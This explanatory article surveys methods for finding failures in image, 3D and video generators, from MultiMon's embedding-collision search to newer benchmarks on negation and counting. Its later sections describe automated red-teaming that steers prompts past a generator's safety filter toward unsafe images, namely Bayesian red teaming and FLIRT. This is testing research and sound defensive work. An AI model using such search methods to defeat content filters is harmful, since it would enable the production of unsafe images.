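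Research on search engines shows how large this effect can be. In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) took systems that rank passages by relevance to a query and re-ordered their results using grades from UMBRELA, a language-model judge. They then evaluated the new rankings with the same grades, and twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1. When evaluated with human grades, which covered only 27 queries, those twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72.

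The re-ordering improved the results by human standards, so the judge was useful for filtering, but its inflated scores made it a misleading measure. The same may be true of GPT-3.5 in MultiMon, though the inflation is probably smaller because GPT-3.5 scores newly written pairs instead of the ones it selected.

Measuring with a different classifier would help, but one closely related to the first may not be different enough. Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, turned eight ranking models from three families into judges. The judges rated their own ranking model highest, followed by others from the same family. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, recommend reserving one family of models for evaluation, or taking a majority vote that excludes any model related to the system under test. They also recommend human labels as an independent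 check. For MultiMon, a few driving engineers could label a hundred pairs without seeing GPT-3.5's answers.

The 95.0% for steered generation is less circular, since GPT-3.5 did not choose the descriptions. Tong and colleagues also looked at the examples and found them consistently related to driving. But they give no relevance rate for pairs written without steering, so it is hard to tell how much the added sentence increased relevance. A classifier that labelled nearly every pair relevant would also produce a rate of about 95%. The Pokémon Go results make this somewhat less likely, because GPT-3.5 rejected about two thirds of the pairs on homonyms.

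### What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

A difference can be relevant without being dangerous. GPT-3.5 classified every pair about quantitative differences as relevant, and the example for that pattern is a car moving "slowly" or "very slowly". A still image can hardly show this difference, and confusing the two would seldom matter as much as confusing a driver who stops at a red light with one who drives through it. Yet each pair counts as one relevant success. To find the worst failures first, a tester needs a separate severity score, such as an expert's rating of what could happen if a driving system learned from the wrong picture.

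The classifier also has to decide what belongs to "self-driving" from the name alone. It has no information about which country's road rules apply, whether the car has cameras or LiDAR, or which situations worry the developer, so it may overlook relevant parts of the domain. For instance, the examples in GPT-4's five descriptions cover a car's movement, its distance from a truck, and people crossing the street, but none mentions a sign, a signal, a lane marking or the weather. The corpus may partly explain these omissions, since people rarely describe lane markings in photo captions. A tester who read only the averages would not notice them.

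Some evidence suggests that the wording of a target affects what automated red-teaming finds. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, had one language model attack five models, one of them a copy of itself, under 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, attacks succeeded 14.6% of the time when the instructions named the whole category, 13.1% when they named the narrower category of loss of life, and 12.5% when they named one specific request within that narrower category. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best, at 22.7%, and the middle level worst, at 16.0%.

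These experiments concerned harmful text, and some of the decline for physical harm came from models refusing openly dangerous requests, which would rarely happen with prompts about lane changes. The figures therefore don't show how precisely a tester should define driving. They do support Feffer and colleagues' conclusion that the coverage of a red-teaming exercise is largely a design decision, and that a success rate is hard to interpret without the instructions behind it. Even MultiMon's added sentence appears in two versions, with examples "relevant to" the domain requested in the paper's main text and examples "in the context of" self-driving in its appendix.

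### Rules, taxonomies and user logs

Newer work often replaces the domain's name with a list of what the domain contains. *Are AI-Generated Driving Videos Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xiang, Rastogi and Zhang, 2025) divides a driving scene into the environment, the weather, the behaviour of the car carrying the camera, and whatever else is happening. Each factor has its own vocabulary. A program might pick "roundabout", "rain", "lane change" and "cyclist in lane", then insert them into one of several sentence templates. The program also removes near-duplicates and repairs contradictions such as "clear night sun".

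With only three entries per factor, this method yields 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, and a tester can see which ones a test has covered. MultiMon does not provide this information for driving. But the templates spread prompts across the domain without looking for weak points, and a hazard missing from the lists will not appear in a template prompt. Xiang and colleagues partly address this by also having a language model write free-form prompts with the four factors as loose hints.

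Explicit rules can define the correct output as well as the prompt. In TrafficImag, Li and colleagues start from real footage of a junction and add or remove a road user. Each affected road user has a structured record of its manoeuvre, route, order of passage and time window. Before any video model runs, a program checks these records against a map of legal connections between lanes. It rejects an illegal exit from a lane, for example, and requires an added vehicle to start in a valid lane and face the right way. Relevance therefore depends on the road layout rather than a language model's assessment. But someone has to draw the map for every site, and TrafficImag covers only two fixed cameras.

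A taxonomy can also be based on the people who use the images. *VISTAR* (2025) organises 2,345 prompts for image generators around 28 combinations of a user's role and an aspect of the image, such as a graphic designer who needs readable text. Each combination has its own scoring method, which is selected using a tag that the generator never sees, so the choice of domain also determines what counts as a correct image. In MultiMon, the domain changes which pairs the program selects or writes, but not the test for success.

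User logs record what people request. *Evaluating and Predicting Distorted Human Body Parts for Generated Images* (2025) combines 250 prompts written by users with 250 machine-generated ones to test pictures of people for distorted bodies. *EvalMuse-40K* (2024) draws 2,000 prompts from a public collection of 1.8 million, arguing that prompts written for benchmarks don't fully reflect users' needs.

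User prompt logs could also serve as the corpus for steered scraping. Tong and colleagues point out that companies hosting a generator can run MultiMon on their own users' prompts, which outside attackers can't see. The starting text also affects what other automated searches find. *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (2025) describes a search for differences between two image generators in which short, abstract starting prompts led to findings about abstract ideas. It recommends mostly unambiguous prompts from a similar domain for more targeted results.

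A log contains only what people have already typed, so it may have nothing on a rare road hazard or a new medical use. One practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming practice, argued that when a domain has no data or templates, experts from that field must supply the first examples and principles. The examples could seed an automated search, and the principles could replace the domain's name in the question put to the classifier.

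## Do failures of the text encoder appear in finished images, 3D objects and videos?

In 2023, Tong and colleagues found at least one wrong image in 80% of the MultiMon pairs they labelled. They showed only selected examples for 3D objects and videos. Newer image generators use other encoders and handle colours, actions and simple positions much better, but they still tend to draw what a prompt excludes and miscount larger groups of objects.

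### The blinded image study

The study compared 100 pairs of prompts from MultiMon with 100 from a baseline. The baseline skipped the search for collisions and started from random pairs of MS-COCO captions. As in MultiMon, a language model then described patterns in those pairs and wrote new pairs. A typical baseline pair was "A woman painting a beautiful landscape" and "A beautiful landscape painting on a wall". Without this comparison, a high failure rate might only mean that the generators struggle with any prompt a language model writes.

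For each pair, Tong and colleagues chose one of four generators at random (Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 or XL, or Midjourney 5.1) and produced an image from each prompt. Two of the authors labelled all 400 images without knowing which system had written the prompts. They saw one image at a time beside both prompts and decided whether it matched the first, the second or neither. A pair counted as a failure if at least one of its images was matched to the wrong prompt or to neither.

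By this standard, 80% of MultiMon's pairs failed, compared with 20.5% of the baseline pairs. With 100 pairs in each group, chance could easily shift either rate by about 8 points, far less than the gap between them.

Some of the gap may come from the labelling task, which was harder for MultiMon's pairs. A picture of a woman at an easel clearly belongs to the first baseline prompt, but a picture of five apples could belong to either "A bowl with many apples" or "A bowl with few apples". An annotator might therefore pick the wrong prompt even when the picture reasonably matches the right one. The roughly 9% of pairs that describe identical scenes affect the result less. Even if all of them counted as failures, 71 of the other 91 pairs (78%) also failed.

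The researchers used the same labels to choose MultiMon's cutoff for CLIP similarity. The share of pairs that failed rose fairly steadily with similarity and jumped at 0.88, where about 65% failed, so they set the cutoff there. A pair just above it will probably produce a wrong image, but about a third of such pairs won't.

The high success rates in the steered driving tests count similar embeddings, not wrong pictures. The labelled pairs came from the general search, so the study gives no failure rate for images of driving.

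### Driving scenes, 3D objects and videos

Tong and colleagues give a set of examples for driving. In the images, a car is in the wrong lane, and other objects have the wrong position or colour. The 3D scene has a stop sign where there should be a yield sign. In the video, generated from the prompt "a car stops for red light", a car in the background drives on.

The researchers made the 3D objects with Shap-E and the videos with VideoFusion, which they considered the best open video generator at the time. In examples unrelated to driving, Shap-E put eight chairs at a dining table instead of four, and VideoFusion produced the turning wind turbine described earlier. For each example, the researchers ran both prompts of a pair and selected one incorrect output. They don't report how many pairs they tried, so the examples show that these errors occur in 3D and video, but not how often. Later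 work on 3D generators provides better evidence.

The wind turbine example shows why video generators need their own tests. A turbine at rest and a turbine in motion can look identical in a photograph, so the same pair of prompts might not reveal a failure in an image generator, but the difference is obvious in a video.

### Generators with other encoders

The four image generators in the study were all likely to depend on CLIP. To see whether the same prompts would cause trouble elsewhere, Tong and colleagues tried 27 of them on DeepFloyd, which uses the T5 encoder, and on DALL-E 3, which uses a proprietary one. They judged the images by hand, and roughly 70% of the inputs failed on each generator. (The percentages in the paper are slightly different from each other, but neither corresponds to a whole number of failures out of 27.)

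All 27 prompts came from figures in an earlier version of the paper, so the researchers had already chosen them as striking failures. They also had no set of ordinary prompts for comparison. Some prompts are easy to judge, such as "a birthday cake with 7 candles" or "a kitchen without refrigerator", but it is hard to say what would count as a wrong picture of "a slightly tall building". The result is good evidence that many of the errors were not specific to CLIP, but 70% is not an estimate of how often DALL-E 3 failed in general.

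The eight systematic failures from MultiMon's separate search on T5 were:

- time of day, such as sunrise and midnight
- negation and opposites
- words with several meanings
- comparatives and superlatives
- real and hypothetical situations
- implied and explicit content
- pronouns
- who does what to whom

Several of T5's failures are also on CLIP's list. Tong and colleagues regard failures involving time of day and pronouns as specific to T5, and they show prompts such as "they are changing tires" that went wrong in T5-based generators but not in CLIP-based ones. These are also selected examples.

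Some of the eight descriptions are poor guides for writing tests. The one for comparatives is nearly identical in wording to the earlier description of a car following a truck too closely. The example for hypotheticals contrasts "If I had a horse" with "I have a horse", but a picture of a person with a horse could reasonably illustrate both.

### Shared components and repair

Generators that use the same encoder can inherit its mistakes, such as CLIP's failure to distinguish "few" from "many". Tong and colleagues connect this with *algorithmic monoculture*, in which systems built from similar algorithms or data make similar errors. A company that switches generators to avoid an error may therefore still encounter it. The results on T5 and DALL-E 3 suggest that similar training data can also lead to shared errors, even when the encoders differ.

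Developers who correct the encoder would also have to train the image model further on the new embeddings, because it learned which pictures go with the old ones. If the corrected encoder gives "few" and "many" clearly different embeddings, the image model has not learned how that difference should change the picture. Every other model that uses the encoder would need further training too.

*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) replaced the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version of CLIP designed to handle negation better. Accuracy on its test, which mixes positive and negated statements, went from 14.5% to 14.9%, within the margin of error. The two runs also used different settings for how strongly the prompt guides the image, so the encoder wasn't the only difference between them. Still, the result is consistent with the expectation that a better encoder does little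 for an image model that hasn't learned to use it.

Training the generator itself has produced larger gains. In *Everything in Its Place*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three generators on 15,400 images whose prompts a language model had rewritten to match the pictures more closely. Accuracy on their test of spatial relations rose by 4.2 to 5.7 percentage points. *Negation without Confusion* (2026) instead modifies the text embeddings of existing generators, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to FLUX.1, to make the generators handle negation correctly.

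### What newer image generators get wrong

MultiMon's image results come from 2023 generators. In *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) tested five generators, some of them newer: Flux, three versions of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, and Stable Diffusion XL. They defined 27 types of failure based on users' complaints, wrote 25 to 30 difficult prompts for each, and had people grade the images. Flux did best, with 51% of its images correct, and Stable Diffusion XL did worst, with 21%.

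The scores behind the average vary widely. Flux attached colours to the right objects in 93% of cases, but no generator produced any correct images in the main counting category, where a typical prompt specified exactly two red apples and three yellow bananas. None reproduced a long passage of text correctly either. MultiMon's 14 patterns do not include this last weakness, since they concern differences in meaning between two prompts, not the spelling of words inside a picture.

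Because the prompts were written to cause failures, the rates are much worse than a typical user would see. In an extra counting test, Stable Diffusion XL got prompts for one object right 14% of the time. *DraCo* (2025) reports that the same generator drew a single requested object 98% of the time on GenEval, an older test with short, simple prompts.

Hayes and colleagues also built an automatic judge. A language model turns each prompt into questions, such as how many apples there are, and a vision-language model answers them from the image. The language model then compares the answers with the prompt. On prompts that some generators got right and others got wrong, the judge agreed with people 67.4% of the time, compared with 57.7% for VQAScore, an earlier automatic measure. The judge is too inaccurate to settle individual cases, but the rates above come from human grades.

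A comparison from August 2026 covers stronger commercial systems. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, took descriptions of real photographs and used a language model to pick the 48 hardest from about 7,000. Each of four generators produced one image per description. GPT-5.4-Pro then wrote a list of weighted criteria for the image, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview decided which ones it met. The score was

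score = max(0, (points earned − penalties) / points available × 100)

For example, one prompt called for a car-shaped mailbox with four tyres and an exact address. FLUX.2 earned 44 of 54 points but lost 17 for broken geometry, invented objects and garbled small print, so its score was (44 − 17) / 54 × 100 = 50.

Every error received one of 11 codes. Besides the types in the table, the codes cover wrong formats, broken constraints, cropped or partial images, and attributes attached to the wrong object. The numbers in brackets count occurrences across the 48 prompts.

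| Generator | Score | Most common failures to deliver a request | Most common errors added by the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 84.8 | wrong count (9), wrong spatial relation (7) | garbled text (16), distorted geometry (12), invented objects (9) |
| FLUX.2 | 82.3 | wrong count (8), missing element (4) | garbled text (19), distorted geometry (16), impossible physics (7) |
| Ideogram 3.0 | 65.7 | missing element (24), garbled text (12) | garbled text (27), distorted geometry (24), invented objects (12) |
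| Hunyuan 3.0 | 63.3 | garbled text (20), wrong count (12) | garbled text (29), distorted geometry (27), invented objects (15) |

Abdoli and colleagues conclude that the two leading generators lose points mainly through miscounts and distorted geometry, but garbled text was the most frequent error for both. Attaching a colour or material to the wrong object is not among the most common failures of any generator, which supports Hayes and colleagues' finding that colours have improved.

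The 2.5-point difference between the top two is too small to rank them. Each made only 48 images, and the model that judged the images belongs to the same family as the higher scorer. Nobody checked its verdicts against human ones. The gap of about 17 points between the top two and the other two is more convincing.

### Negation

Negation was the most reliable of MultiMon's failure patterns in 2023, and it remains a serious problem in generators that encode prompts with language models. Elfatairy and colleagues tested eleven generator configurations on matched prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". Detection models checked for the cup before checking its colour, so a generator could not pass by leaving the cup out. Nine of the eleven did worse on a single negated statement than on a single positive one. Qwen-Image, whose encoder is a language model, scored 67.5% on positive statements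 and 35.2% on negated ones.

The drop was largest for colour, from 85.0% to 31.3%. A generator that chose at random among the test's ten colours would avoid the forbidden one 90% of the time, so including the word "red" in a prompt seems to make red more likely to appear, even when the prompt rules it out. For 41.5% of the failed statements across all categories, the image showed exactly what the prompt had forbidden.

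Stable Diffusion 1.5, a much older generator based on CLIP, satisfied 44.1% of the single negated statements, more than Qwen-Image did. But it satisfied only 36.1% of the positive statements, and a generator that often fails to draw a property when asked will also leave it out more often when told not to draw it, so the higher score doesn't mean that it understands negation better.

A larger test supports the same conclusion for whole objects. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, paired prompts such as a desk with a lamp and a desk without one. People who saw only the image and the name of the excluded thing found it in 87.3% of the images that FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512 made from the negated prompts. The annotators sometimes disagreed, but disagreement alone is hard to accept as an explanation for such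 a high rate.

This test also comes close to measuring erroneous agreement in finished images. The open generators started both images of a pair from the same random noise, and the two images had an average CLIP image similarity between 0.93 and 0.96. Some similarity is correct because the desk should stay the same, but human labelers found that the lamp usually stayed too.

Two commercial generators did somewhat better. Gautam and colleagues used a program to score each image for the excluded thing, then subtracted the score under the negated prompt from the score under the positive prompt, so a perfect generator would get 1. GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093, against an average of 0.027 for the three open generators on the same prompts. These automatic scores are too pessimistic, because people found full success in 6.2% of a sample where the program found it in 0.5%, but even 6.2% is very low.

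### Counting

Generators have improved on simple prompts that combine colours, positions and small numbers. On GenEval, Stable Diffusion XL scores 0.55 and Qwen-Image 0.91. Some systems' true rates may be higher than their scores, because GenEval's automatic checker makes mistakes. *EPIC* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 audited 227 images from one recent method that the checker had rejected, and judged 83.7% of them correct.

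Larger numbers remain difficult. *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) tested a small version of FLUX.2 that uses the language model Qwen3-4B as its encoder. An automatic counter found the right number of objects in 66% of images when the prompt specified two, 52% for four, 20% for six and 9% for eight. The counter became unreliable in crowded images, so people counted some of those. They found a median of nine objects when the prompt specified 30.

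*NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) compared generators on requests for 1 to 100 objects. The score is 1 for an exact count and falls in proportion to the error. On requests for up to 25 objects of one kind, FLUX.2 [dev] scored 0.56 and the smaller Stable Diffusion XL scored 0.55. Both scored about 0.08 for counts above 75, although people and detectors often disagreed in that range. Half of the prompts also asked for effects such as blur or overlapping objects, which make counting harder.

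Some miscounts may have nothing to do with the encoder. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that an image has room for a limited number of distinct objects, and that two objects placed in the same spot merge into one. If a generator places n objects at random among M spots, the expected number lost is roughly

n(n − 1) / (2M)

With 100 spots, 10 objects lose about 0.4 on average, 20 lose 1.8 and 40 lose 6.9, so the losses grow much faster than the number of objects requested. Consistent with this, prompts that asked for a grid scored 0.45 on average, compared with 0.32 for a random arrangement. The model doesn't account for generators sometimes drawing too many objects, and the researchers don't claim that merging is the only cause. But if merging is a major cause, changing the encoder won't fix it.

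### Which of the 14 patterns have faded

The table matches MultiMon's patterns with the closest categories in two of the newer tests and gives the share of correct images or answers. The figures for Flux come from Hayes and colleagues, and those for Qwen-Image from Wang and colleagues, who used multiple-choice questions about images made from long prompts. Guessing would get about 20% of those questions right. Both tests included Stable Diffusion XL, which relies on CLIP.

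| MultiMon pattern | Closest category | Stable Diffusion XL | Newer generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | colours on the right objects | 40% | 93% (Flux) |
| Attributes | colour, shape and material | 53% | 77% (Qwen-Image) |
| Action and state | human actions | 45% | 72% (Flux) |
| Action and state | objects in motion | 57% | 78% (Qwen-Image) |
| Subtle differences | emotions | 33% | 77% (Flux) |
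| Temporal differences | tense and aspect | 23% | 58% (Flux) |
| Spatial relations | objects in relation to each other | 10% | 50% (Flux) |
| Spatial relations | position | 32% | 56% (Qwen-Image) |
| Spatial relations | relative size, length or quantity | 19% | 29% (Qwen-Image) |
| Spatial relations | one object partly hiding another | 22% | 31% (Qwen-Image) |
| Semantic roles | reversed roles, such as a unicorn riding a man | 0% | 7% (Flux) |
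| Negation | excluded objects | 46% | 25% (Flux) |
| Numerical differences | exact counts of several objects | 0% | 0% (Flux) |

Confusion over attributes has declined the most. Generators also handle actions, emotions and tense substantially better than before, but still make many errors with them. They now often put an object on the correct side of another, but do little better than guessing when one object must be three times taller than another or partly hide it. Seedream 4.0, the best of the 23 generators in that test, got only 32% of the comparison questions right.

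Failures on reversed roles, negation and exact counts have persisted. Flux's lower score for negation may be due to chance, since it is based on about 28 prompts, but nothing suggests an improvement. The newer negation tests also cover MultiMon's "absence or presence" category, because a desk without a lamp is an example of both. None of these tests closely matches the categories for quantifiers, near synonyms, homonyms, granularity or subject identity, so it is unknown whether those failures persist.

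Wang and colleagues see the text encoder as a key reason for the progress, because generators with language models or T5 as encoders generally beat those with CLIP alone. But the encoder may not explain all of the progress. Qwen-Image also differs from Stable Diffusion XL in its training data and size (20 billion parameters versus 3.5 billion), and Spingarn and colleagues found that image models work out much of a prompt's meaning themselves.

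The newest generators may do better than any of these figures. None of the tests described here includes OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 or GPT-Image-2.5, both of which *GenOlympiad* (2026) lists in its references.

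## How do methods that look at each output choose the next prompt?

Closed-loop methods evaluate each output and use the result to choose the next prompt. Unlike MultiMon, they can reveal faults that arise in the image model. But each evaluation requires generating an image or video, so the program has to learn as much as possible from each result.

### Counting distinct failures

The aim is to find as many different failures as possible before time or money runs out. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, express this as an optimisation problem, which in words is:

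maximise the number of failing prompts found

while sending only N prompts to the generator

and keeping the similarity among the failing prompts at or below D

The judge scores each output from −1 to 1, and a prompt fails if its output scores above 0. Without the limit on similarity, a program could find one failing prompt and use the rest of its budget on near-copies.

Lee and colleagues measure similarity between prompts with Self-BLEU, which reflects how many words and word pairs each prompt shares with the others, so it catches copies but misses paraphrases. "A cake with seven candles" and "seven lit tapers on a birthday dessert" share few words but test the same weakness in counting. A count of failing prompts can therefore greatly overstate the number of separate faults, which is what a developer wants to know.

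### Following the gradient

SAGE, a system that Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023) present in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, gets the most information out of each attempt, but it needs access to the generator's internals. With that access, it can calculate a *gradient*, which shows how a small change to each number in the input would change the judge's score. Every prompt begins with a template such as "A photo of a cat". The judge is a group of image classifiers that estimate how likely the picture is to contain the cat, and SAGE changes the input to lower that estimate:

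new input = old input − r × α × sign(gradient of the judge's score)

Here α is the step size, and r is a random number between 0 and 1 that helps the search escape dead ends.

SAGE builds a prompt that a person could type, one word at a time. The language model LLaMA first generates candidates for the next word. Because words can't be changed gradually, SAGE then optimises an artificial embedding for that position, keeping it close to the candidates' embeddings, and adds the nearest real word to the prompt. It repeats this until the sentence is complete, up to ten times.

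SAGE also searches the random noise from which diffusion starts. This is harder, because the gradient fades as it passes back through hundreds of denoising steps. Liu and colleagues therefore added a shortcut from the starting noise to an intermediate step and removed it before producing the final image. They describe four failure modes:

- **Natural prompts that the generator misreads.** Stable Diffusion 2.1 usually handled "A photo of a cat and fish" well. When "fighting" replaced "and", 97% of the images had no cat.
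- **Noise that distorts the picture whatever the prompt.** These starting points form connected regions and look statistically ordinary, so users can hit them by chance.
- **Noise that leaves out the object.** The picture looks natural but shows only a typical background. For five fragile categories, ordinary random sampling produced such images 2.7% of the time with Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9.2% with version 1.5 and 50.5% with GLIDE, an older generator.
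- **An artificial embedding that overrides the prompt.** Added to "A photo of a cat", one such embedding makes the generator draw a car.

The last of these would mislead a test that relies on CLIP. The altered prompt has a CLIP similarity of 0.742 with "A photo of a cat" and only 0.546 with "A photo of a car", although the picture shows a car. But the embedding matches no real word, so it matters mainly where someone can feed embeddings directly to the generator.

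For natural prompts, people confirmed that 59.8% of SAGE's searches on Stable Diffusion 2.1 succeeded, compared with 6.4% for a simpler search that also used LLaMA. SAGE succeeded 52.1% of the time on DeepFloyd, which has the T5 encoder. The threshold for success was lenient, requiring only that more than 10% of the images from a prompt be wrong, but successful prompts on Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced an average of 67.5% wrong images.

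A search for pictures that lower a classifier's score will also find some that merely fool the classifier. People agreed with only 32.5% of the failures that an early version of SAGE found. The figure rose to 77.5% after Liu and colleagues added a classifier that was trained on object outlines and is less sensitive to texture and style. Each comparison used 40 runs, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

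The template also limits what SAGE can find. Someone testing driving scenes could make a traffic light the key object and find prompts that make it disappear. To find lights of the wrong colour, they would need a different classifier.

### Predicting a score before generating

Commercial generators rarely expose their internals, but Lee and colleagues' method, Bayesian red teaming, needs only the judge's score for each output. It starts with a large pool of prompts and predicts which ones are worth generating images from. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, a language model wrote a pool of about 79,000 prompts, and the generator's own safety filter was the judge.

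The search first tests a random sample of prompts from the pool. It then fits a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the score of an untested prompt from the scores of tested prompts with similar embeddings. The model also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which is large when the search has tested no similar prompts.

To choose the next prompt, the method calculates each candidate's *expected improvement*, the average amount by which its score would exceed a reference value, counting any shortfall as zero. In standard Bayesian optimisation, the reference is the best score so far. Lee and colleagues cap each past score at 0, the failure threshold, when they set the reference, because they want many failures rather than one extreme output.

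Suppose, using invented figures, that the reference is 0 and the search has two candidate prompts. The Gaussian process predicts a score of 0.05 for the first, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and −0.10 for the second, with a standard deviation of 0.40. The expected improvements are about 0.05 and 0.11, so the search tests the second prompt, which will probably pass but would reveal a new area to explore if it failed.

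The full method also subtracts a penalty for repetition:

value of a prompt = predicted score − λ × Self-BLEU with the failures already found

The program raises λ when the failures become too alike and lowers it when they are varied enough. A second version of the method can also replace words in the prompts, so it can go beyond the original pool.

Most published measurements are of chatbots. With 20,000 queries to the chatbot BlenderBot and the same pool of prompts, random selection produced offensive replies 0.8% of the time, Bayesian selection 10.3%, and the Bayesian version that edits prompts 39.1%. Lee and colleagues report that their method also beat the alternatives on Stable Diffusion.

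The predictions help only if similar prompts tend to get similar scores. That is plausible for nudity or violence, where many related prompts produce related images. It is less plausible for a miscount, because "four cups on a table" and "nine cups on a table" may have nearly the same embedding even though the generator gets only one of them right. This method computes embeddings with a version of DistilRoBERTa, the encoder MultiMon uses as its reference for meaning, so if a tester used the method to look for wrong content, its predictions would not reflect differences in meaning that the encoder fails to capture.

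### Using past successes as examples

*FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) replaces the statistical model with a language model that imitates examples. FLIRT gives the language model a short list of prompts that have produced unsafe images and has it write a similar one. Two classifiers then check the resulting image, one for nudity and one for inappropriate content in general. If either classifies the image as unsafe, FLIRT may add the new prompt to the list.

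The first list consists of prompts that people wrote. Mehrabi and colleagues compared several rules for updating it. A *queue* drops the oldest example each time, so the handwritten prompts soon disappear and the search can drift from its original purpose. A *stack* replaces only the newest example, which preserves the purpose but limits how much the list can improve. The *scoring* rule tries the new prompt in each position and keeps whichever version of the list has the highest score:

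list score = λ₁ × effectiveness + λ₂ × diversity

Effectiveness is the sum of the two classifiers' probabilities that each prompt's image is unsafe. Diversity is the sum of (1 − the cosine similarity of the two prompts' embeddings) over every pair of prompts.

To see what the second term does, take an invented list of two prompts, A and B, with effectiveness 1.6 and 1.2 and a similarity of 0.3. A new prompt, C, has effectiveness 1.8, but it is almost a copy of A, with a similarity of 0.9. Its similarity to B is 0.4. With λ₁ = 1, the possible lists score as follows:

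| List | Effectiveness | Diversity | Score if λ₂ = 0 | Score if λ₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (no change) | 2.8 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| A and C | 3.4 | 0.1 | **3.4** | 3.5 |
| C and B | 3.0 | 0.6 | 3.0 | **3.6** |

If FLIRT selects prompts only for effectiveness, it keeps the two near-copies, and the language model will probably write more prompts like them. With the diversity term, C replaces the prompt it resembles and B stays.

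Mehrabi and colleagues ran each rule for 1,000 rounds on Stable Diffusion 1.4, starting from three different sets of examples, and reported the share of unsafe images and the share of unique prompts. As with success and relevance rates, these two shares determine only a range for the number of rounds that yielded a new failing prompt, which the last column gives. "Stochastic few-shot" is an older method that Mehrabi and colleagues used for comparison. The scoring rules in the table reward only effectiveness.

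| Rule | Unsafe images | Unique prompts | Different failing prompts per 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 85.2% | 57.1% | 423 to 571 |
| Scoring and stack combined | 69.7% | 97.3% | 670 to 697 |
| Stack | 63.1% | 94.2% | 573 to 631 |
| Queue | 54.2% | 40.3% | at most 403 |
| Stochastic few-shot | 33.6% | 97.8% | 314 to 336 |

The scoring rule has the highest success rate, but the combined rule finds at least 99 more different failing prompts. On a version of Stable Diffusion with moderate safety measures, the scoring rule succeeded 90.8% of the time, but only 30.8% of its prompts were unique, so it found at most 308 different failures. Comparing the rules by success rate alone would therefore lead a tester to choose the wrong one. The last column may also overstate what the search found, because it counts different wordings rather than different faults.

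Raising λ₂ made the prompts more varied and the attacks less successful. The score can include other aims in the same way. When Mehrabi and colleagues added a term that rewards harmless wording, the share of openly toxic prompts fell from 82.7% to 6.7%, and the success rate fell from 93.2% to 53.6%.

FLIRT also tested how much its method depends on the classifiers by randomly reversing up to 20% of their verdicts. The scoring rule still had the highest success rate. But random errors are easier to tolerate than consistent ones. If a classifier consistently mistakes raw meat for gore, every prompt about a butcher's shop looks like a success, and the list will fill up with such prompts. SAGE's early classifiers had this sort of consistent weakness.

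### Searching a tree of concepts

Unlike FLIRT and Bayesian red teaming, which pursue whichever prompts look promising, *FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works through a fixed vocabulary of 758 things and 437 attributes. The search begins with single things, such as "dog", then adds one attribute ("jumping dog") and then a second. The generator makes 25 images for each combination, and a vision-language model picks the best description of each image from a list. A combination fails if fewer than 80% of the chosen descriptions match the prompt.

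With up to two attributes, there are about 7.36 million combinations, far too many to test. The program skips every extension of a combination that has failed. If the generator can't draw a dog, a bad picture of a jumping dog adds little information. Skipping these extensions reduces the number of images needed and removes one kind of repetition from the results. The program chooses what to test next by training a small model on the results so far. For example, if a generator fails at several large movements by the same animal, it will probably fail at others. This ordering found failures about twice as fast.

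In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the search tested 439,467 combinations with 25 images each, about 11 million images in all, and found 247,430 failures. The failure count is a poor measure of the number of separate faults, because "jumping dog", "jumping cat" and "jumping horse" count as three failures even if the only problem is jumping. The count also depends on the 80% threshold, since a combination that is drawn correctly 75% of the time still counts as a failure.

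For a domain such as surgery, a tester could replace the general vocabulary with names of instruments, organs and procedures. The search would then cover those terms systematically but miss anything the tester left out.

A method can also learn its search rule instead of using a designed one. *LLM-Assisted Red Teaming of Diffusion Models* (2024) does this with deep reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices through trial and reward. The method can survey a generator's failures broadly or explore one area closely, and a user then selects the most likely failure from a summary.

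### A person chooses the topics

People who need a generator for a particular job may have no seed prompts or classifier. *Interactive Visual Assessment for Text-to-Image Generation Models* (Mi, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes DyEval, which starts from a topic the tester names. A language model writes five prompts on that topic, the generator makes four images for each prompt, and the tester marks every image as a pass or a failure.

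If most images pass, the language model suggests three narrower topics and the tester chooses the next topic. In one test of Stable Diffusion 3, the search moved from "Spatial relationships" to "Size comparison and scaling" after the generator failed with a cat and a mouse. It then moved to "Relative size comparison with animals" because the generator had drawn mountains and villages well but not whales and ships.

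If many images fail, DyEval looks for the part of the prompt responsible. It breaks the prompt into objects, attributes and relations, splits these into two halves and tests each one. When Stable Diffusion 3 failed on a long description of an embroidered silk kimono, repeated splitting led to the prompt "A kimono", which also failed.

Sometimes a prompt fails even though each half passes on its own. The generator handled "A tiny black crescent moon" and "A big white cloud" separately, but failed when the prompt combined them. In such cases, DyEval keeps one half whole and adds back smaller and smaller pieces of the other. The generator still failed when the prompt combined the moon with a plain "cloud", so the cloud's size and colour did not cause the failure. Finally, a language model reads the record and writes a hypothesis about why the generator failed, with some evidence from these smaller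 tests.

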